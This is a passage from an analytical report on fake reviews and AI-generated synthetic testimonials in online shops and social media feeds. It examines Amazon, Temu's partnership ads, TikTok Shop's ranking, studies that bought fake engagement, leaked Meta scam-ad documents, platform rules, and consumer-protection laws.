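The Amazon loss of fifteen cents is far smaller than the loss of about 12% that Akesson and colleagues found, but it averages over everyone in the market, including the many who would have bought an honest product anyway and got it slightly cheaper. In the mock shop that Akesson and colleagues used, every shopper saw the worst of five products with a fake rating. The total loss in the Amazon model is about $1.1 million, or a little over $6 for each extra unit that the sellers with fake reviews sold. Not all of that loss falls on the people who bought those units, but the $6 figure gives a better idea of how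 much a fake review can harm someone it persuades.

Mistrust of ratings did surprisingly little harm to shoppers. Suspicious shoppers make many mistakes, such as passing over a good product with an honest 4.8 stars, but they usually end up with something almost as good. With prices held fixed, mistrust alone cost the average shopper only one cent. When sellers could change their prices, she gained three cents, because highly rated sellers whose ratings people doubted had to compete on price. In 2025, Gandhi and colleagues concluded more cautiously that price competition largely offsets the harm from mistrust.

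Those lower prices come out of honest sellers' profits, which mistrust alone reduces by 1.7% in the 2024 figures. The model also holds the set of sellers fixed, so it cannot show whether some honest sellers would leave or never enter a market where nobody believes their ratings. If enough of them left or stayed out, shoppers would lose more than the few cents they save. The estimates therefore support the claim that shoppers discount honest reviews along with fake ones, but not the claim that this does them much direct harm.

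### What Amazon gains from policing fakes

Amazon takes a share of each sale, 10% in the model, so the last column of the table shows how its revenue would change under different policies. Starting from the market as it was, with both fakes and suspicion:

- If Amazon quietly deleted every fake and shoppers stayed suspicious, its revenue would fall by about 0.8%. This is the costliest policy in the short run, because shoppers would stop overrating bad products without thinking any better of good ones.
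- If it deleted every fake and shoppers came to trust ratings again, its revenue would rise by about 1%.
- If it persuaded shoppers that ratings were reliable while leaving the fakes up, its revenue would rise by about 1.7%.

The most profitable policy would therefore be to advertise strict enforcement and remove only as many fakes as it takes to be believed. Gandhi and colleagues doubt that a platform could keep shoppers' full trust while leaving all the fakes in place, since people who keep buying disappointing five-star products eventually stop trusting the ratings. But even if that trust didn't last, a company could still find the first year's profits attractive.

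Versions of the study differ on whether Amazon benefits from fake reviews. The text of the December 2024 draft states that Amazon would lose slightly if it eliminated fakes and the mistrust they cause, but the draft's revenue table shows a gain of about 1%. Gandhi and colleagues' conclusion in the August 2025 version, that fakes "ultimately harm the platform", agrees with the table and is the one to rely on. Gandhi and Hollenbeck's 2023 presentation is also inconsistent. It shows platform revenue 0.2% lower with fakes, but its closing slide lists higher platform profits among their effects.

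This evidence only partly supports the economic models in which platforms profit from lax enforcement. Amazon would be better off if it had no fake reviews and shoppers fully trusted its reviews. But it loses money when it deletes fakes and shoppers haven't yet noticed the change, which may take years. A 1% gain also has to cover the cost of enforcement. Visible enforcement, such as the Yelp alerts that Watson and colleagues tested, could help shoppers notice sooner.

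The delays that He and colleagues observed may have been deliberate, or Amazon's detectors may have needed several weeks of data. The need for data is a weaker explanation for why Amazon did not demote those products in search, because by then it had already decided which reviews to delete.

### From stores to social media feeds

Shops are unusually good places to study fakes because honest buyers later review the same product on the same page. People who install the app after seeing the weeping woman's post and regret it may leave a bad rating in an app store or cancel a subscription, but the social network that showed them the post usually gets no record of either. To repeat He and colleagues' test for a feed, researchers would have to find apps promoted with invented customers, match them with similar apps promoted without them, and compare cancellations and refunds a few months later.

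The costs also differ. The Amazon seller in the example spends $19 on a fake review and is more likely to do so if the product has a high markup. Inventing a customer in a feed requires no purchase, refund or accomplice, so a different mix of sellers may do it, and the gap in quality between 0.41 and 0.64 may not hold there.

Amazon's data also come from 2019 and 2020, before sellers could generate convincing text and video at almost no cost. But late deletion is probably a problem in feeds too. Deleting content after 53 days would accomplish even less there than it did on Amazon, because most posts get their views within days.

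The finding about mistrust is the least likely to transfer. Suspicion led to lower prices for Amazon shoppers because competing products were listed side by side and sellers could respond to doubt by charging less. A woman who stops believing posts about GLP-1 drugs gets no such benefit, since a patient who posts about side effects can't lower a price to win back her attention. She may then scroll past a real patient's warning.

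## Audits of synthetic testimonials in social media feeds

Researchers who study social media feeds lack data on later purchases, so they have mostly counted synthetic testimonials and their views. These counts can show that platforms carry synthetic testimonials and that people see them. Showing that a feed amplifies them also requires evidence that it gives them more reach than comparable authentic posts.

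Synthetic testimonials can collect millions of views without any amplification. Suppose a platform carries 1,000 posts about supplements, 300 of them synthetic, and the posts get a total of 10 million views. If the synthetic posts get 3 million, both kinds average 10,000 views per post. If they get 5 million, a synthetic post averages about 16,700 views and an authentic one about 7,100. An auditor who looked only at the synthetic posts would find millions of views in both cases and couldn't tell whether those posts were getting more than their share.

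Finding synthetic testimonials in a feed is enough to support the argument that platforms share responsibility for deceptions they knowingly show, but the complaint that ranking systems reward fabrication requires evidence that those systems amplify the testimonials.

### Paid reach for invented creators

The largest documented case involves the shopping site Temu. *Temu spent up to $962 million on ads* (Edwards, 2026), an article in Fortune, describes an analysis by Online Risk Labs (ORL), a Czech non-profit that researches cybersecurity and online risks. ORL studied Temu's partnership ads, which are creators' posts that Temu pays Meta to show as ads on Facebook and Instagram. The creators earn an agreed fee or a share of sales.

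Temu's most heavily promoted creator in Europe was Ya Lili, who almost certainly does not exist. Her posts ran in 109,541 Temu ad campaigns over 16 months, about 225 a day, and people saw them more than a billion times. She had 183,000 followers on Instagram and another 129,000 on Facebook, where her name was "Must good" and her location was "England, Birmingham, MO, United States". In one of her videos, a man on a beach tries to rub dirt off his arm and fails, then a woman wipes it clean with a bath mitt. A link below the video leads to the mitt on Temu.

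ORL took its data from the public ad library that the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to maintain. Edwards notes that no such database exists for the United States.

| What ORL counted in the UK and the EU | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Ads from Temu's 31 official pages | Over 9 million | January 2025 – April 2026 |
| Views of those ads | 134 billion | January 2025 – April 2026 |
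| Partnership ads, as a share of Temu's ads | 65.8% | January 2025 – April 2026 |
| Partnership ads, as a share of views | 49.6% | January 2025 – April 2026 |
| Top 100 creators' share of partnership ads | 74% | January – April 2026 |
| Views of the top 100 creators' ads | 16.9 billion | January – April 2026 |

ORL judged that 73 of the top 100 creators were likely fake. Only eight had verified their identity, and only six were based in the EU or the UK, compared with 28 in Russia and 19 in China. Seventy-three accounts had changed their handle at least once, and one had changed its name 15 times. None of these signs is conclusive, since real creators sometimes rename their accounts and a real person in Russia can promote gadgets to Europeans. Edwards does not explain how ORL combined the signs, but the number of accounts with changed handles equals the number judged likely fake, so ORL's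 count may depend heavily on handle changes. ORL's manager, Vendula Prokůpková, thinks real people account for at most 15–20% of the top 100.

The spending figure of up to $962 million is also an estimate, which ORL made by multiplying the ads' reach by an average price. Partnership ads received about 66 billion views, so the figure implies a price of about $14.50 per thousand views. Two advertising experts whom Fortune consulted found the data and estimates plausible. But the total covers partnership ads from all of Temu's creators, more than 12,000 accounts, many of them legitimate. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the money went to fake accounts.

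Temu may have used the accounts deliberately, or scammers may have set them up to collect its money. Rob Leathern, a former Facebook product director, told Fortune that Temu might be running such ads on purpose if it thought they were cheaper or worked better. Luke Stillman, a media consultant, suspected that the company was "lazy, not sketchy", and pointed out that creators play a much larger part in online shopping in China than in Europe. Edwards found no evidence that the ads were fraudulent, and shoppers who ordered the mitt presumably received it.

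The case shows that synthetic testimonials appeared in feeds on an enormous scale, but not that Meta's system amplified them, because Temu paid for the views. Partnership ads made up 65.8% of Temu's ads but received 49.6% of the views, so they averaged about half as many views each as its other ads. This does not show that Meta's system disfavored them, because Temu may have spent less on each one. The figures also compare partnership ads with ordinary ads, rather than fake creators with real ones.

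By September 4, four days after the story was published, 90 of the 100 accounts carried no Temu ads, according to Edwards (2026) in *Temu axed its $1 billion network of fake accounts on Meta*. Between the weeks of August 17 and September 7, Temu's weekly partnership ads fell from 115,114 to 64,008, but its total fell only from 166,523 to 147,013, so it must have run about 31,600 more ads of other kinds in the later week. Temu could evidently do without most of these creators at short notice, but this does not show whether it had known the accounts were fake.

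An ad library works well for studying an advertiser that uses its own name. Indicator's *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers*, an investigation of apps that make fake nude images, found that Meta's library accepted payers called "ddd" and "111". A researcher could not have added up Temu's ads if the company had advertised under a few hundred such names. *Analysis of the online advertising fraud ecosystem on Meta platforms*, a study by the Austrian media regulator KommAustria, concludes that providing a library is not enough to deal with fraudulent advertising.

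### Videos chosen by expected sales

On TikTok Shop, the shopping service inside TikTok, an automated system decides which product videos to promote. Sellers post videos themselves, and affiliates (people who earn a commission on what they sell) post many more. TikTok's *GMV Max* (2026) describes the system, whose name refers to gross merchandise value, the total value of goods sold. It works roughly as follows:

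1. The seller chooses products to promote, a budget and a target return on investment.
2. GMV Max pools the approved videos about those products, including the seller's ordinary posts, affiliates' posts and paid advertisements.
3. It tests the videos and promotes the ones that bring the best return.

None of these steps depends on whether anyone in a video has used the product. Shopifreaks' *TikTok Shop side hustlers are losing affiliate income to AI-generated influencer videos* (2026) cites a July 2026 Business Insider report that the system was putting more AI-made videos into people's feeds. Some brands use AI to make several versions of a post that has led to many sales. Others publish hundreds of videos a month without paying a creator or sending out a sample.

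A Chinese account of the same investigation, 凤凰网科技's *社交媒体带货博主注意了* (2026), mentions AI-made characters who use pressure washers or pet brushes to clean things within seconds, in ways that defy physics. If shoppers believe such a demonstration, it will probably sell more brushes than an honest video in which the job takes ten minutes, and GMV Max will promote it more. Refunds could in principle correct this, but TikTok lists only affiliate commissions, coupons and platform fees as costs in a new version of the formula, which it is still testing.

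Counting commissions could also lead the system to favor videos that sellers make with AI. Suppose $100 of advertising behind an affiliate's video brings in $400 of sales, on which she earns a 15% commission, or $60. Her video returns $4 for every dollar spent if the system counts only the advertising, but $2.50 if it also counts the commission. The seller owes no commission on its own AI-made video, so that video would need only $250 of sales from the same $100 of advertising to match hers. An AI video made by an affiliate would not have this advantage, because the seller would owe a commission on it too.

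Human affiliates say that AI clips are taking advertising money and sales from them, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok Shop is filling with AI-generated product videos and avatars* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. They may well be right, but they would lose income even if TikTok treated every video alike. If 100 human-made videos share a million views, each averages 10,000. If 300 AI-made videos then compete for the same million and the ranking favors no video, the average falls to 2,500, and the affiliates lose three quarters of their views.

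The little evidence on whether AI videos do better than human ones is anecdotal and mixed. Business Insider saw a screenshot showing tens of thousands of dollars in sales by one maker of AI videos. An executive at Third, a social commerce company, said his team tests ideas with AI characters and then hands the successful ones to human creators, who usually get better results. EMARKETER's *AI reshapes TikTok Shop’s affiliate playbook* cites an Adobe survey in which 40% of creators said AI-assisted content consistently performs better. That figure is nearly useless here because Adobe sells AI tools and "AI-assisted" includes genuine videos that only used AI to tidy the captions.

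The appliance maker SharkNinja told its affiliates that they would forfeit their commissions if they promoted its products with AI-generated content. Its chief commercial officer said the company wanted "real consumers seeing real products being used by real people." TikTok barred AI-generated voices from shopping livestreams in June 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok bans AI-generated voices in shopping livestreams*). It still allows recorded AI videos that carry a label and make no false claims.

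### Many attempts and a few hits

Synthetic testimonials for health products are easy to find. *The Council for Responsible Nutrition Responds to NYT's AI Wellness Influencer Investigation* (McEvoy, 2026) describes a July 2026 New York Times video for which reporters examined hundreds of social media ads for supplements. Many featured AI-generated doctors or practitioners of Eastern medicine with invented diplomas on their office walls. *Your Wife Won't Recognise You* (Kaur) describes others in which an ordinary-looking woman shows how she has changed after 50 and then 77 days of taking beetroot. One ad claimed a herbal supplement had helped treat kidney disease better than medication.

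The Times also interviewed Pamela Wundrow, a 71-year-old retired truck driver with an autoimmune disease. She ordered moringa capsules from a brand called Rosabella after seeing Facebook ads, and learned months later that some of her pills were part of a salmonella recall. She says her health got worse while she was taking them, but she doesn't know whether they were the cause. It is also unclear whether the ads she saw were made with AI.

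An earlier Times article, republished as The Star's *An Amish avatar and an AI monk are pitching supplements* (2026), profiles Josemaria Silvestrini, the man behind Melanskia, an AI-generated Amish woman with more than 300,000 Instagram followers. She recommends a drink mix that supposedly removes "industrial waste" from the liver. Her account does not disclose that she is artificial. Silvestrini leaves the videos to more than three dozen independent creators and plans to pay for a clinical study when he can afford one. Some buyers wrote on Amazon that the mix had helped them, and another called it an "AI SCAM". The happy buyers may be sincere, but, like the man with the heart capsules, they cannot tell whether the mix has helped them.

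Reporters look for striking examples, so their samples cannot show how common such ads are or how well the typical one does. Indicator's *AI-generated doctors are dispensing dubious health advice* counts more than two dozen accounts with synthetic medical professionals and a combined following of over 8.5 million, but Indicator did not set out to find synthetic doctors with few or no followers. Harrison Dupré's report on the weeping women has the same limitation. Human influencers are also a poor standard of honesty in this market. McEvoy cites an analysis of 105 supplements that German influencers promoted on Instagram, in which none of the influencers warned about overdoses or mentioned interactions with other drugs.

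404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* describes how Harry Chang, a creator from New Zealand, made a video promoting a Rosabella supplement. He copied another account's script and changed it to present the supplement as a remedy long used in Asia or Africa. He used AI to generate a woman in a surgical mask pointing excitedly at a second woman on a stage, and to voice the speaker. The video got 1.3 million views on TikTok, and Chang says it earned him $67,420.

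A competitor, Humann, has sued Rosabella's parent company, Ambrosia Brands, alleging that it coached creators to make such videos. Ambrosia argues in court filings that Humann has not alleged facts showing that Ambrosia induced or contributed to the creators' conduct. Rosabella had earlier told 404 Media that it did not use AI-generated accounts.

Chang's success is weak evidence of how the average synthetic testimonial performs, because these videos are so cheap that a seller can afford many failures. Kaur describes a Chinese agency with 40 employees that makes about 1,200 AI videos a day for TikTok Shop, at roughly $10 each. At that price, a seller can buy 100 videos for $1,000. If 99 of them get 1,000 views each and the other gets 1.3 million, the average is about 14,000, although nearly all of them failed. A real customer has only one story about her liver, and she can't post 99 other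 versions if few people watch it.

Sellers can gain a large audience from a neutral ranking system by posting more videos. A platform could limit this without judging whether any testimonial is true, for example by restricting how many near-identical product videos it recommends.

The most systematic count of automated accounts also includes much content unrelated to products. *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025), by the European research group AI Forensics, tracked 354 TikTok accounts that automate the production of AI content, in 20 languages, for one month. The accounts published over 43,000 posts, mostly made with AI, which received 4.5 billion views, or about four posts a day per account and 105,000 views per post. TikTok had labelled less than 1.38% of the content as AI-generated, and 55% of the AI content had no label. Nearly a third of the accounts showed sexualized female bodies, and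 others spread false news.

The way AI Forensics found the accounts would produce a high average number of views per post even without amplification, so the average of 105,000 does not establish that TikTok amplified them. The researchers started from TikTok's main recommendation feed, trained an account to receive more synthetic content, and moved from one account to others like it. Accounts whose posts TikTok rarely recommended were unlikely to enter the sample. Human creators found in the same way would also look unusually popular. Researchers could remove much of this bias by comparing views per post with those of human accounts collected from the same feed, on the same subjects and with similar numbers of followers.

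According to *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* (Southern, 2026), TikTok has since announced that it will test ways to detect accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, finance and medicine. Medical content would include some supplement testimonials, but the plan does not appear to cover AI-made demonstrations of pet brushes.

### Bought likes and what platforms remove

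Some researchers test platforms by buying fake engagement. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga bought fake likes, comments, shares, views and followers between September and November 2025. The researchers had set up 28 fake accounts on seven platforms and published 126 posts on non-political subjects. Ten commercial sellers delivered more than 100,000 units of fake engagement from 30,011 accounts. The researchers then checked how much of it remained on the platforms.

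| Platform | Fake engagement still online after four weeks, 2024 | The same, 2025 | Fake accounts removed after five weeks, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 62% | 43% | 82% |
| YouTube | 79% | 56% | 55% |
| VKontakte | 99% | 70% | 96% |
| Facebook | 93% | 79% | 39% |
| Instagram | 99% | 84% | 22% |
| TikTok | Nearly 100% | 68% or 83% | 4% |
| Bluesky | – | 100% | 55% |

The study gives two figures for TikTok in 2025. The higher one better fits the study's text, which groups TikTok with Instagram among the weaker performers. Whichever figure is correct, all six platforms that the researchers had also tested in 2024 did better in 2025.

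VKontakte, a Russian social network, removed nearly all the fake accounts but left 70% of their engagement in place. Deleting an account doesn't necessarily delete its likes, so a ranking system that uses likes could still count those from accounts the platform has already identified as fake. Removal can also come too late, as it did on Amazon. About 76.5% of the engagement the researchers ordered arrived within three days, down from 96% in 2024, so likes removed in the fourth week have probably already had most of their effect.

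Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues counted how much fake engagement appeared and how much remained, but did not measure how many real people saw the posts because of it. With a small change to the design, the researchers could publish pairs of similar posts, buy likes for one randomly chosen post in each pair, and compare how many genuine users the platform showed each post to. If the bought likes made no difference, removing them would matter mainly for readers who trust the counts.

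The study also compares AI-generated posts with manually created ones, but again by how quickly fake engagement was delivered. It arrived faster on AI-generated posts on X and Instagram, and on manual posts on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte. The researchers treat slow delivery as a sign that a platform is resisting fake engagement, so on their reading the last three may be better at recognizing automated AI content. With an average of 18 posts per platform, this is weak evidence even about fake engagement, and no evidence about which kind of post a feed ranks higher.

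In a separate test, the researchers ran advertisements for AI-generated posts from fake accounts that they had bought. For €130, five platforms delivered 206,234 views. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues observe that in advertising "the platform itself becomes the amplifier." The platforms did sell reach to fake accounts, but the test does not show that a fake account gets more for its money than an honest advertiser, because the researchers ran no ads from an honest account for comparison.

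Platforms often act on a particular fake once an outsider points it out. TikTok removed the fake engagement from the posts the researchers showed it and left it on the others. TikTok and Meta took down the examples the Times sent them. The accounts described in *Scammers seem to be using deepfake and AI-generated influencers on TikTok* (Little, 2025), an article for the watchdog Media Matters, had apparently disappeared within six days. Ordinary reports lead to far fewer removals. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported a sample of the fake accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of them. Platforms' responses to journalists are therefore a poor guide to how they treat fakes that nobody writes about.

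### A comparison that would measure amplification

ORL could already use the ad library to roughly compare the creators in Temu's top 100 who seem real with those who seem fake, based on the average reach of their ads for similar products in the same country and week. But the library doesn't directly record what Temu spent, so a fake creator's ad might reach more people simply because Temu spent more on it.

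An experiment could hold the money constant:

1. Several hundred buyers record short, honest testimonials about products they own.
2. For each recording, the researchers make a second video in which an AI-generated person speaks the same words in a similar room.
3. They publish both versions from accounts of the same age and with the same number of followers, and spend either nothing or the same amount on promoting each.
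4. They count how many people the platform shows each version to, and later how many viewers buy the product and how many return it.

An audit would need many pairs of videos, because one lucky video can get more views than hundreds of others combined. Since the audit would show invented speakers to people who hadn't agreed to take part, researchers should test only low-stakes products, such as blenders, and tell viewers afterwards that the speakers were invented.

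This design is seriously limited because both versions use the same words, so it measures only the advantage of an artificial speaker. A seller who invents a customer can also invent her story, and a detail such as the forgiving sister may attract more viewers than the artificial face does. A second experiment should let marketers write any testimonial for an AI-generated customer and compare the results with those of the best testimonials they can get from real buyers. The marketers should make the same number of videos of each kind, so that the fakes don't do better just because they had more attempts.

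Platforms could run such audits far more easily than outsiders. Meta already tests how partnership ads affect sales. *Meta says partnership ads cut incremental purchase costs 45% in EMEA tests* (Rijo, 2026) reports that advertisers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa paid 45% less for each additional purchase when partnership ads made up 30% of a campaign. The tests used a confidence level of 92%, below the customary 95%. Meta could run a similar test with verified creators in one campaign and unverified ones in another, and publish the reach of each.

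If the AI-generated speakers reached more people than human speakers using identical words, the ranking system would be favoring speakers because they are synthetic. If they reached far more people only when marketers could invent the story, the advantage would come from fabrication, and a human actor reading the same script might do just as well.

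## Company records, platform rules and laws

Platforms rarely publish tests like these, but leaked documents from Meta show how much the company earned from dishonest advertising and how much of that income it was willing to lose. Reuters reported on the documents in November and December 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the prizewinning articles.

### What Meta earned and what it would give up

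In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of its revenue that year, about $16 billion. According to another document, Meta earned about $7 billion a year from "higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud. Users saw an estimated 15 billion of these ads a day, and anyone who clicked on one was likely to see more, because Meta's system tailors ads to people's apparent interests.

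Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. Reports may have fallen because there were fewer scams or because people stopped reporting them. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

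Meta's systems estimate the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud, and the company bans the advertiser only if it is at least 95%. By the reasoning applied earlier to demotion, this threshold makes sense if banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudulent one in place. Someone who worries about false positives could defend that, but Meta's treatment of advertisers of different sizes is harder to defend. Meta blocked small advertisers only after they had been flagged for financial fraud at least eight times, while some big spenders remained on the platform with more than 500 strikes. Big spenders run more ads and so probably attract more mistaken strikes, but that may not explain the whole difference.

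Likely scammers below the 95% threshold have to pay more to win Meta's ad auctions. Suppose a suspect buys a million views at $10 per thousand, for $10,000. If Meta raises the price to $13 and the suspect then buys only 700,000 views, views fall by 30% but Meta's income from the ad falls by only 9%, to $9,100. Stone said that in tests these "penalty bids" reduced scam reports and slightly reduced total ad revenue. Like a demotion, the penalty lowers an ad's reach according to how likely the advertiser is to be dishonest. But the scammers who take the most money from each victim can best afford the higher price.

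In the first half of 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. At $7 billion a year, higher-risk scam ads would have earned Meta about $3.5 billion in those six months, so the cap equaled about 4% of that income. Revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake also counted towards the cap. The team could have removed more than 4% of the scam ads if Meta counted only its net loss after other advertisers bought the empty slots. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, although the manager in charge had told staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

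Meta's business with Chinese advertisers provides the clearest evidence that it could have done more. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese ad revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. When a staff member later asked whether Meta would punish large Chinese agencies whose accounts had run many banned ads, a colleague said no because "the revenue impact is too high." Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide.

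In the Chinese case, Meta had tools that halved the problem and then stopped using some of them, so the difficulty of detecting fraud does not explain what happened. The case fits the model by Dery and colleagues, in which a store ignores alerts when its commission exceeds the damage to its reputation. Meta's documents include a similar comparison between fines and revenue. The company expected penalties of up to $1 billion, but earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that carried higher legal risk. According to one document, its leaders decided to act only when regulators were about to, though Stone denied that this was company policy. Meta did plan to reduce the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% by the end of 2026.

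### Scam ads and synthetic testimonials

Scam ads and synthetic testimonials overlap only partly. A fraudulent investment ad may contain no testimonial, and a testimonial from an invented woman may promote a bath mitt that works and arrives on time. The creator Temu promoted most in Europe almost certainly does not exist, but in its own documents Meta treats Temu and Shein as its largest advertisers, not as a source of its fraud problem. The two companies together spent $17 million a day on its ads in 2024.

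No public figure, including the $16 billion, measures what Meta earns from synthetic testimonials. The documents are relevant because they show how Meta weighed enforcement against revenue. A company that limits how much revenue it will lose by stopping fraud seems unlikely to give up more to stop invented praise for products that work, unless it faces legal pressure or pressure from its advertisers.

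Partnership ads give a rough idea of the money involved in promotion by creators. Belcourt's machine-written summary of Meta's earnings call for the first quarter of 2026 puts their annual rate (recent revenue scaled up to twelve months) above $10 billion, more than twice the rate a year earlier. That is equivalent to about 5% of Meta's total revenue for 2025, which Campaign Asia's *Meta hits $200 billion revenue milestone on AI-powered ad surge* gives as $200.97 billion.

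Most of this money may come from ads with real people who disclose that a brand is paying them. But Meta earns it whether or not the creator exists, and checking creators' identities would cost money and probably drive some of them away. Meta also makes money directly from AI-made ads. Marketing Dive reports that Meta's video-generation tools had reached an annual revenue rate of $10 billion by the end of 2025. This figure is separate from the one for partnership ads, though the two may overlap.

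### TikTok Shop's rules

Some platforms have restricted AI-made selling even though they could profit from it. TikTok Shop published new US rules for sellers and creators on May 23, 2026. Under the central rule, quoted by Net Influencer, broadcasters should avoid "non-real-time verbal interaction", such as AI voices and recorded audio. Sellers who break the rules can lose commissions, posts or their accounts.

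PPC Land's *TikTok Shop's quality rules ban AI voices and still images from lives* (2026) describes the ban on AI voices as also covering recorded shopping videos, but the quoted wording concerns livestreams. That wording also bans recordings of human voices, so the rule seems intended to protect live conversation rather than human speech as such. A recording of either a human or an AI voice can't respond when a shopper asks to see the inside of a jacket.

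Recorded videos, by contrast, must be shot in a real-world environment, with camera movement, and show the creator's face alongside the physical product. Read literally, these requirements would exclude any video made entirely with AI. But *AI Videos Are Flooding TikTok Shop*, a blog post by the marketing agency Be Bold Digital, describes a separate TikTok Shop policy that permits AI-generated content if sellers disclose it and represent the product accurately. The same policy forbids cloning an influencer's voice to fabricate a personal endorsement. That protects real influencers, but it is less clear that it stops a seller from inventing a customer who does not resemble any real person.

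TikTok's general rules also rely on labels. Rodrigue (2026), in *TikTok AI disclosure policy*, reports that TikTok has labelled more than a billion videos as AI-generated. That figure does not show what share of AI-made videos have labels, and AI Forensics found no label on more than half of the AI content in its sample.

SharkNinja refuses to pay affiliates for AI-made videos, which goes further than TikTok's rules. The decision is simpler for a brand, because the brand is harmed if a fake demonstration disappoints buyers, whereas TikTok can still earn money from other brands.

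### What platforms promise about ranking

The large platforms have rules about what people may post, but their promises about what their systems promote are narrower. Most of those promises concern originality, quality or the use of AI rather than whether an endorsement is genuine.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote at the end of 2025 that the company needed to label AI-generated content, show users more about who is posting, and keep improving how it ranks original content. More information about accounts could help viewers recognize an invented customer. Ranking for originality would not help with this, because an invented customer's story can still be original. A real buyer whose unboxing video resembles thousands of others might even rank lower.

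YouTube tells creators in its help pages that disclosing altered or synthetic content will not limit a video's audience. This policy removes one reason to hide AI use, although a label can still lower a video's ranking by reducing clicks. In January 2026, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, said the company was building on its systems against spam and clickbait to reduce the spread of low-quality, repetitive AI content. These systems could catch a seller who uploads a hundred versions of one testimonial, but probably not one who uploads a single good version.

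Pinterest and TikTok let users adjust how much AI-generated content they see. Since October 2025, Pinterest has offered a setting for seeing fewer AI-generated images in categories such as beauty, fashion and home decor. The following month, TikTok announced a slider for seeing more or less AI-generated content. These settings make the use of AI a direct input to ranking, without the company deciding what everyone should see. But they filter by the use of AI, not by authenticity, so they do not suit someone who wants to hear from real customers. That person would need a setting to choose whether to see recommendations from people the platform has not verified as buyers.

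### Why a platform sells AI presenters and restricts them

TikTok offers marketers tools for making the kind of content that it limits. A month after publishing the livestream rules, it launched Symphony Agent, which generates new promotions from trending campaigns and from text and visual prompts (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok adds new AI creation tools for marketers*). In November it gave its Symphony advertising platform a newer video model (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok updates its AI video ad tools*).

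A platform can consistently sell AI tools and limit their use. A seller who uses an AI presenter keeps all of the savings, but if viewers become bored or suspicious, every seller on the platform loses some sales. Suppose 100 sellers share a feed, and each switch to an AI presenter saves that seller $10 a day but lowers every seller's daily profit by 20 cents because viewers trust the feed a little less. A seller who switches alone gains $9.80, but if all 100 switch, each saves $10 and loses $20. A platform that takes a share of everyone's sales therefore has a reason to stop sellers before they all switch, while still selling AI tools to those who would save a lot or do little harm.

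Gupta (2026), in *AI content is about to get labelled, watermarked and scrutinised on TikTok*, reports a similar view from Donatas Smailys, chief executive of Billo, which supplies brands with videos by creators. He argues that TikTok plans to act against AI spam to protect ad performance, not because it takes a moral position on the technology. His company competes with AI-made videos, so he has an interest in the subject, but his explanation fits what TikTok has done. 凤凰网科技 adds that viewers often notice unnatural AI videos and question them in the comments. It also reports that a TikTok Shop executive has described fraudulent sellers using AI to create products and shops that do not exist.

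If TikTok restricts AI content because fakes reduce sales, it values authenticity as a means and will protect it only as long as fakes keep reducing sales. A platform with this motive would restrict clumsy AI videos first and might never restrict convincing ones that sell well. In livestreams, a synthetic presenter that could answer questions naturally in real time might satisfy the purpose of TikTok's rule while violating its wording. Whether TikTok relaxes the ban when such presenters become common would be a good test of its motive.

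### Whom the laws bind

Four recent laws apply to at least some fabricated endorsements. They differ in whether they regulate the seller, the platform that carries the endorsement, or the ranking itself.

| Law | In force since | Binds the seller | Binds the platform | Binds the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on reviews and testimonials | October 2024 | Yes | For its own conduct, but not for hosting reviews | No |
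| New York law on synthetic performers | June 2026 | Yes | Not for carrying other people's ads | No |
| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | April 2025 | Yes | Yes, if it publishes reviews | Arguably, where reviews determine it |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | If it uses AI to make a deepfake | If it supplies or uses the AI tool | No |

### The US rule and its enforcement

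The US rule comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's main consumer protection agency. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) lists six prohibited practices:

- writing, buying, selling or publishing fake reviews and testimonials
- paying for reviews on condition that they are positive, or negative
- reviews by company insiders who do not disclose their connection
- company-run websites that pose as independent review sites
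- suppressing negative reviews, through intimidation or misleading selection
- buying or selling fake followers, likes and views

Under the rule, a review or testimonial is fake if the reviewer does not exist, did not use the product, or misrepresents what happened. This is close to this report's definition of an inauthentic endorsement, and it covers synthetic customers even if they are labeled as AI-generated. The rule also treats secret refunds sensibly. A seller breaks it by paying only for praise, but the Taobao rebates would not break that part of it because they rewarded informative comments, whether positive or negative. The rule exempts businesses that merely host consumer reviews, so a social network does not violate it by showing a seller's invented customer to a million people.

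Venable's *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule* (2025) gives the maximum penalty as $53,088 per violation. At that rate, 2,000 fake reviews could in theory cost a company $106 million, but the FTC has brought few cases. In December 2025 it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies. DLA Piper (2025) took the letters as a sign that the agency would look for violations, not just act on those it found during other investigations.

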